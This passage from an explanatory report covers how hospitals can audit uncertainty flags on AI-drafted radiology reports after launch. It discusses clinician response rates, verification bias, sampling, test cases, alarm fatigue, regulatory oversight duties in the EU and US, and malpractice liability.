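A less favourable explanation is that the tool improved the writing more than the care. The trial found no clear improvement in the specific actions it checked. The two groups had similar rates of antibiotic use in patients with fever, new diagnoses of high blood pressure, and diagnosis of malnutrition in children. The results are consistent with a modest benefit to patients or none. An evaluation of uncertainty flags would also have difficulty detecting a benefit, because errors that change treatment are rare and only some cause measurable harm.

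### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The trial's physicians also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, so most of these alerts deserved attention.

| Clinician's response to the advice | Share of 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Followed fully | 19.5% |
| Followed in part | 57.3% |
| Not followed | 23.2% |

Clinicians rejected the advice in 232 of the 1,000 cases, a simple override rate of 23%, which is far lower than for most drug alerts. But the physicians considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those included all 232 rejections, clinicians had followed some or all of the advice in at least 484 of them. Partial responses were evidently often inadequate. A radiologist might similarly respond to a flag by changing "there is fluid" to "there may be fluid" without looking at the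 image again, and software that counts edits would record this as a success.

The trial added no incentives or enforcement to encourage use of the tool, so its figures may be closer to what an ordinary hospital would see than those from the coached period. But the two studies measured response differently, so comparing their figures directly would be unreliable.

Agweyu and colleagues give these figures for the trial as a whole and don't report how they changed from week to week. The only evidence on response over time therefore comes from the 11 weeks of the 2025 study, and managers were working to improve response during most of that period. Clinicians have paid less attention to other alerts over many months, and nobody has reported whether Penda's clinicians kept responding after the coaching became routine or ended.

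## Auditing flags after launch

Penda's software counted the problems that clinicians left unresolved, so managers knew how often this happened. A radiology department needs similar counts for its flags, but it also needs to check the drafts without flags, because its logs won't show errors that both the software and the radiologist missed.

Monitoring after launch seems to be rare. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 106 randomised trials of software that advises clinicians through the patient record. Only three trials reported any continuing check on the software's performance, and only 14 of the 96 that used alerts measured alert fatigue. The review excluded imaging software, so radiology may differ.

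### What to record about flagged drafts

Suppose a department produces 10,000 drafts a month and uses flag B from the threshold example. The flag appears on 250 of the 500 drafts with a significant error, and on 475 correct drafts.

| Measure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Flag rate | Software log |
| PPV | Reviewers check a random sample of flags, including dismissed ones |
| Response to correct flags | Share of correct flags after which the signed report no longer contains the error |
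| Time to dismissal | Software log |

Reviewers have to include dismissed flags in the audit, or alarm fatigue will look like a fault in the software. Suppose the department counted a flag as correct only if the radiologist fixed an error. If radiologists fixed 90% of the flagged errors, the measured PPV would be 31% (225 of 725 flags). If they grew tired of flags and fixed only half, it would be 17%, even though the flags were just as accurate. Reviewers should also read the signed sentence instead of counting edits, which may be cosmetic.

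The share of flags dismissed within two seconds is more useful than the average time to dismissal, because a few flags left open during a phone call can distort the average. A fast dismissal is not necessarily careless, since the radiologist may already have checked that part of the image.

The department should break these measures down by radiologist, by finding and by month, but not all at once. Even if reviewers checked every flag, each of 20 radiologists would have only 12 or 13 correct flags a month. For a radiologist who responds properly to 90% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about 17 percentage points with one month of data and about seven with six months.

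### Why edit logs flatter a flag

The log of radiologists' corrections is even less reliable for unflagged drafts. Radiologists check flagged drafts more closely, so they find more of the errors there, and the flag appears to have caught most of the errors that exist. This is verification bias, which arises when people check a test's results more carefully in some cases than in others.

The table uses the same flag in both columns. Radiologists are assumed to correct 90% of flagged errors and either 40% or 10% of unflagged ones.

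| | Radiologists correct 40% of unflagged errors | Radiologists correct 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged errors corrected | 225 of 250 | 225 of 250 |
| Unflagged errors corrected | 100 of 250 | 25 of 250 |
| Flag's sensitivity, judging by the edit log | 69% | 90% |
| Flag's true sensitivity | 50% | 50% |
| Errors left in signed reports | 175 | 250 |

As radiologists grow careless with unflagged drafts, the flag's sensitivity calculated from the edit log rises from 69% to 90%, while 75 more errors reach patients' records each month. A department that relied on the log would mistake automation bias for an improvement.

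To avoid this, another radiologist has to read a random sample of unflagged cases without seeing the draft or the signed report. Reviewers then compare the new reading with both. Any significant error they find in the draft is one that the flag missed, and the signed report shows whether the first radiologist caught it. The new reading is blinded because, in the studies of adult CT described earlier, second readers found far fewer major discrepancies when they could see the first report.

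### How many reports to read again

If a share p of unflagged drafts contain an error, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is:

(1 − p)^n

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. If reviewers find no errors in 300 reports, the department can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. A rate of 1% would still mean 93 errors a month among this department's 9,275 unflagged drafts.

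The reading times below assume 189 seconds per X-ray, Northwestern's average without a draft.

| Upper limit wanted | Reports needed, all free of error | Time for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 16 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 158 hours |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,575 hours |

Random samples are a poor way to find rare, severe errors. If one draft in 2,000 wrongly rules out a pneumothorax, a random sample of 300 drafts has an 86% chance of including none with that error.

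For these errors, the department could instead list every patient who had a chest drain inserted for a pneumothorax, or whose CT showed one soon after the X-ray, and check the draft report for that X-ray. A few dozen cases would show how often the draft missed the pneumothorax and whether a flag appeared. However, this search also has a verification bias, because it omits patients whose pneumothorax nobody suspected.

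The department can also sample more heavily from drafts that narrowly missed being flagged, if it weights the results. Suppose reviewers read 200 of 1,000 borderline drafts and find 16 errors, then read 200 of the other 8,275 and find four. Each error found represents five errors in the borderline group and about 41 in the other group, so the estimated total is 80 + 166, or 246 errors, most of them in drafts that weren't borderline. Without weighting, the estimated error rate would be 5% instead of 2.7%.

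### Two readers and an arbiter

When errors are rare, a single reader's mistaken objections can outnumber the real errors. The imperfect judge from the discussion of reader disagreement recognises 75% of faulty drafts and wrongly rejects 5% of correct ones. In a sample of 1,000 unflagged drafts, 27 of them faulty, this judge would reject about 20 faulty drafts and 49 correct ones, so the department would report an error rate of 6.9% instead of 2.7%.

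Two readers, with an arbiter who decides when they differ, give the same result as a majority vote of three. If all three are as good as this judge and make independent mistakes, they reject about 23 faulty drafts and seven correct ones, or 3.0% of the 1,000 drafts. The arbiter needs to review only about 100 of them. In practice their mistakes will overlap, so the real improvement will be smaller. Where experts would reasonably differ, the arbiter should record the point as unsettled, not as an error.

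Auditing 300 reports a quarter would take two readers about 32 hours, and the arbiter would review about 30 cases. Based on Northwestern's figures, AI drafting would save the department about 245 hours a quarter, so the time spent on the audit is acceptable. Auditing 1,000 reports a month would take more time than drafting saves.

### Planted test cases

A quarterly sample of 300 would include only about eight unflagged errors, too few to measure how often radiologists correct them. The department can measure this with test cases. It gives radiologists a simulated worklist of old X-rays, with drafts whose errors reviewers already know, and counts how many errors the radiologists correct. If the drafts contain 100 errors in unflagged sentences and radiologists correct 40% of them, the margin of error is about ten points either way.

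The audit is the best source of test cases because it collects faulty drafts that the model wrote. Errors that a researcher invents may be easier or harder to spot than the model's own. The test cases should also include drafts that omitted findings.

The measured correction rate will probably be higher than in routine work, because people read more carefully when they know they are being tested and when errors are more common than usual. A realistic error rate of 5% would require 2,000 drafts to test 100 errors. A department can accept a higher error rate if it keeps that rate constant, uses new cases of similar difficulty each time, and watches the trend in the correction rate.

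Test cases should stay out of the live worklist. Someone could act on a false report that reached a patient's record, and even a harmless test would delay a real patient's reading. Radiologists should know that tests take place and agree beforehand how managers will use the results. Among the trials that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 50 of 106 waived consent and 25 sought it from clinicians, alone or together with patients. But those trials generally gave clinicians advice meant to be correct. Giving radiologists a draft known to be wrong mildly deceives them, so consent matters more.

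### Trial periods with hidden flags

Before launch, the software can compute flags for several weeks without showing them, so that the department can measure the flag rate, the PPV, and how often radiologists correct errors without flags. The department can measure how radiologists respond to the flags only after launch, when it can switch the display on and off in randomly chosen weeks and compare the signed reports.

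The benefit of a flag is much easier to detect this way than the harm. Suppose radiologists correct 50% of flaggable errors when flags are hidden and 90% when they are visible. About 50 flagged drafts in each group, 17 of them faulty, would usually be enough to detect the difference. If visible flags also lowered the correction rate for unflagged errors from 50% to 40%, detecting that drop would take about 385 faulty unflagged drafts per group, and reviewers would have to read more than 14,000 drafts in each group to find them. A single hospital could confirm the benefit within days, but several hospitals would need to pool their data to measure the harm.

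During weeks when flags are hidden, the screen should show that they are off. Otherwise radiologists may be reassured when they see no flag. The death in Penda's control group is a reason to keep showing flags for potentially fatal findings, or to have someone else act on them.

### Measuring alarm fatigue

The research on alerts gives little guidance on how to tell when alarm fatigue has set in. Ray and colleagues searched for definitions of alarm fatigue in 22 systematic reviews of alerts for physicians. Only one had a working definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. The reviews most often reported the number of alerts (12 of the 22), the override rate (10) and the acceptance rate (10). Only three reported whether overrides were appropriate.

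Ray and colleagues propose measuring alarm fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. The fall has to be sustained because a busy season can temporarily reduce responses. They say the measure is hypothetical and needs testing.

It also needs adjusting for flags. Dismissing a false flag is an appropriate response, so a radiologist who dismissed every flag unread would respond appropriately 66% of the time with flag B. With a PPV of 3.4%, the earlier estimate for sentence flags on good drafts, the figure would be about 97%. The department should therefore track responses to correct flags separately.

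Suppose reviewers check 300 flags a month, about 100 of which turn out to be correct. If radiologists responded properly to 90% of correct flags over a three-month baseline, a fall to 80% in one month would be statistically significant, but a fall to 85% would not. Even if nothing has changed, there is about a 26% chance that at least one month in a year will show a significant fall. Requiring two such months in a row makes a false alarm much less likely.

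A baseline doesn't help if clinicians' response to flags is poor from the first day, as it was at Penda, so the department also needs a minimum. Every figure and trigger point in the dashboard below is illustrative.

| Measure | Baseline | Latest | Trigger for review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 7.3% | 7.5% | Below 5% or above 10% |
| PPV | 34% | 33% | Below 25% |
| Proper response to correct flags | 90% | 79% (80% the month before) | 10 points below baseline for two months, or below 70% in any month |
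| Flags dismissed within two seconds | 15% | 34% | Twice the baseline |
| Unflagged drafts with a significant error (quarterly) | 8 of 300 | 9 of 300 | 15 of 300 |
| Test errors in unflagged text corrected (twice a year) | 40% | 24% | 15 points below baseline |

Here the flag rate, PPV and number of unflagged errors are steady, so the software has probably not changed. Radiologists dismiss flags faster and miss more of the correct ones, which suggests alarm fatigue. They also correct fewer of the test errors in unflagged text, which suggests automation bias. If the PPV had fallen too, the department would look first at the software and consider resetting the threshold.

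Before blaming fatigue, managers should check for staff shortages, new radiologists and a change in the mix of flags. They should also look at individual results, since an average of 79% could mean everyone's results have dropped a little or a few people have stopped responding.

### Removing flags that do not help

*Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records* (Ng, Kansal and colleagues, 2023) describes how a hospital group in Singapore reduced its alerts on a large scale between 2018 and 2021. A committee of clinicians, pharmacists and informatics staff reviewed the most frequent alerts and changed or removed seven of them.

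Two alerts were removed completely. One prompted doctors to record that each new patient should be resuscitated if necessary. The hospital decided to assume this unless a doctor wrote otherwise. The other was a reminder about urinary catheters, which doctors usually overrode.

The committee also narrowed four alerts about unreviewed allergies. These had appeared whenever staff placed an order, even for a blood test, and had gone to nurses who were not authorized to update the allergy record. Dentists, who needed the alerts, had not been getting them.

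The number of interruptive alerts fell by 59.6%, from about 297,000 to 120,000 a month, even though the number of different alerts grew from 54 to 360. The share that staff acted on reportedly rose from 8% to 54.7%, but the 8% figure is doubtful. The seven alerts made up 81% of the total in 2018 and, according to the paper, staff acted on 32.6% of them, so the overall rate should have been at least 26%. The improvement is still large, although "acted on" means only that someone chose an option other than dismissing or acknowledging the alert. Nobody checked whether the chosen action was carried out or was right.

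Ng and colleagues estimate that the programme saved 3,600 hours of staff time a year, based on an average of 6.1 seconds per alert. They measured that time only after the programme, so the saving was smaller if staff had been dismissing the old alerts faster.

The evidence on safety is also limited. The hospitals reported no serious harm linked to the changes. They tracked catheter infections only in intensive care, where the rate rose from 3.39 to 4.26 per 1,000 catheter days, and at the community hospital, where it rose from 2.68 to 3.57. Both increases could easily be due to chance, but they could also mean that removing the catheter alert did some harm.

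A radiology department can make similar decisions for each type of flag. Suppose flags about spinal wear appear 60 times a month and 12 of them mark real errors. Radiologists fix 11 of those errors, but would have fixed six without the flag. The department gets five extra trivial corrections for 60 interruptions and should probably drop the flag. Pneumothorax flags might appear 40 times with only two correct, yet be worth keeping if they prevent one missed pneumothorax. If the department had compared the flags by PPV alone, it would have kept the spinal wear flag (20%) and dropped the pneumothorax flag (5%).

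In Singapore, every new alert also needed a clinician to take responsibility for it and a plan for measuring it after launch. Departments could reasonably require the same for flags, and remove any that the responsible clinician cannot show to be helpful.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI, including AI in medical devices that need approval from an outside body. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says suppliers must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, interpret its output and "remain aware" of automation bias. *EU AI Act human oversight* adds that, under Article 26(2), the organisation using the system must give those people the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

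A warning banner might make radiologists aware of automation bias without helping them catch more errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. The rates at which radiologists correct flagged and unflagged errors would be more direct evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

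These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028; the Act's last provisions had originally been due by August 2027. A product already on the market by 2 August 2028 is exempt until its design changes significantly, which could happen quickly if the developer keeps updating the drafting model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The regulation also requires the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

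The duties may shrink before they take effect. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing device law is strong enough to replace some of the Act's requirements, potentially including Article 14. That power does not cover hospitals' duties under Article 26. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a separate proposal would stop the high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. A Council of the EU report says that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

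In the United States, the FDA's expectations apply mainly to manufacturers. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency said that they should generally have "a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). In April 2026 it still planned to finalise that guidance, according to MedTech Dive, and AI guidance is among its priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

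Final guidance from August 2025 is more specific, but it covers manufacturers that want advance approval for planned software changes. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) says these manufacturers' update procedures should describe real-world monitoring, including how often it happens, what triggers action and how to return to an earlier version. A hospital could ask for the same terms in its contract, and for access to the logs of confidence scores and flags needed for an audit.

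Rules specific to drafting tools are not yet settled. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments on topics including monitoring after launch. The discussion paper considers how independently a device acts and how serious an incorrect output would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). It had received more than 500 comments by November (RAPS's *GenAI*).

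### Liability for a dismissed flag

Radiologists also have to consider how a dismissed flag would look in court. Grayson Baird of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in two hypothetical cases, one about a missed brain bleed and the other about a missed chest abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). Participants were more likely to blame the radiologist if AI had detected the abnormality, but less so if they were told the AI's error rates (AuntMinnie, *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*).

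A follow-up by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, is closer to a dismissed flag. The study gave 282 participants a case in which AI correctly marked a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after reading the scan once, compared with 53% after reading it twice. If the groups were equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points.

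Both experiments used written cases instead of real trials, and the AI reported an abnormality, whereas an uncertainty flag only marks a sentence as doubtful. Jurors might still be harsh on a radiologist who signed a sentence that the software had flagged. Displaying the flag's record with it, such as "4 in 10 such sentences needed correcting", might help the radiologist's defence. Showing flags after a first reading might also help, if the radiologist then looks at the image again.

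Fear of liability could also make radiologists respond to flags too readily. They might weaken correct sentences or recommend unnecessary scans because a dismissal would remain in the log. The audit should also count the correct sentences that radiologists changed and the follow-up scans they recommended after a flag.
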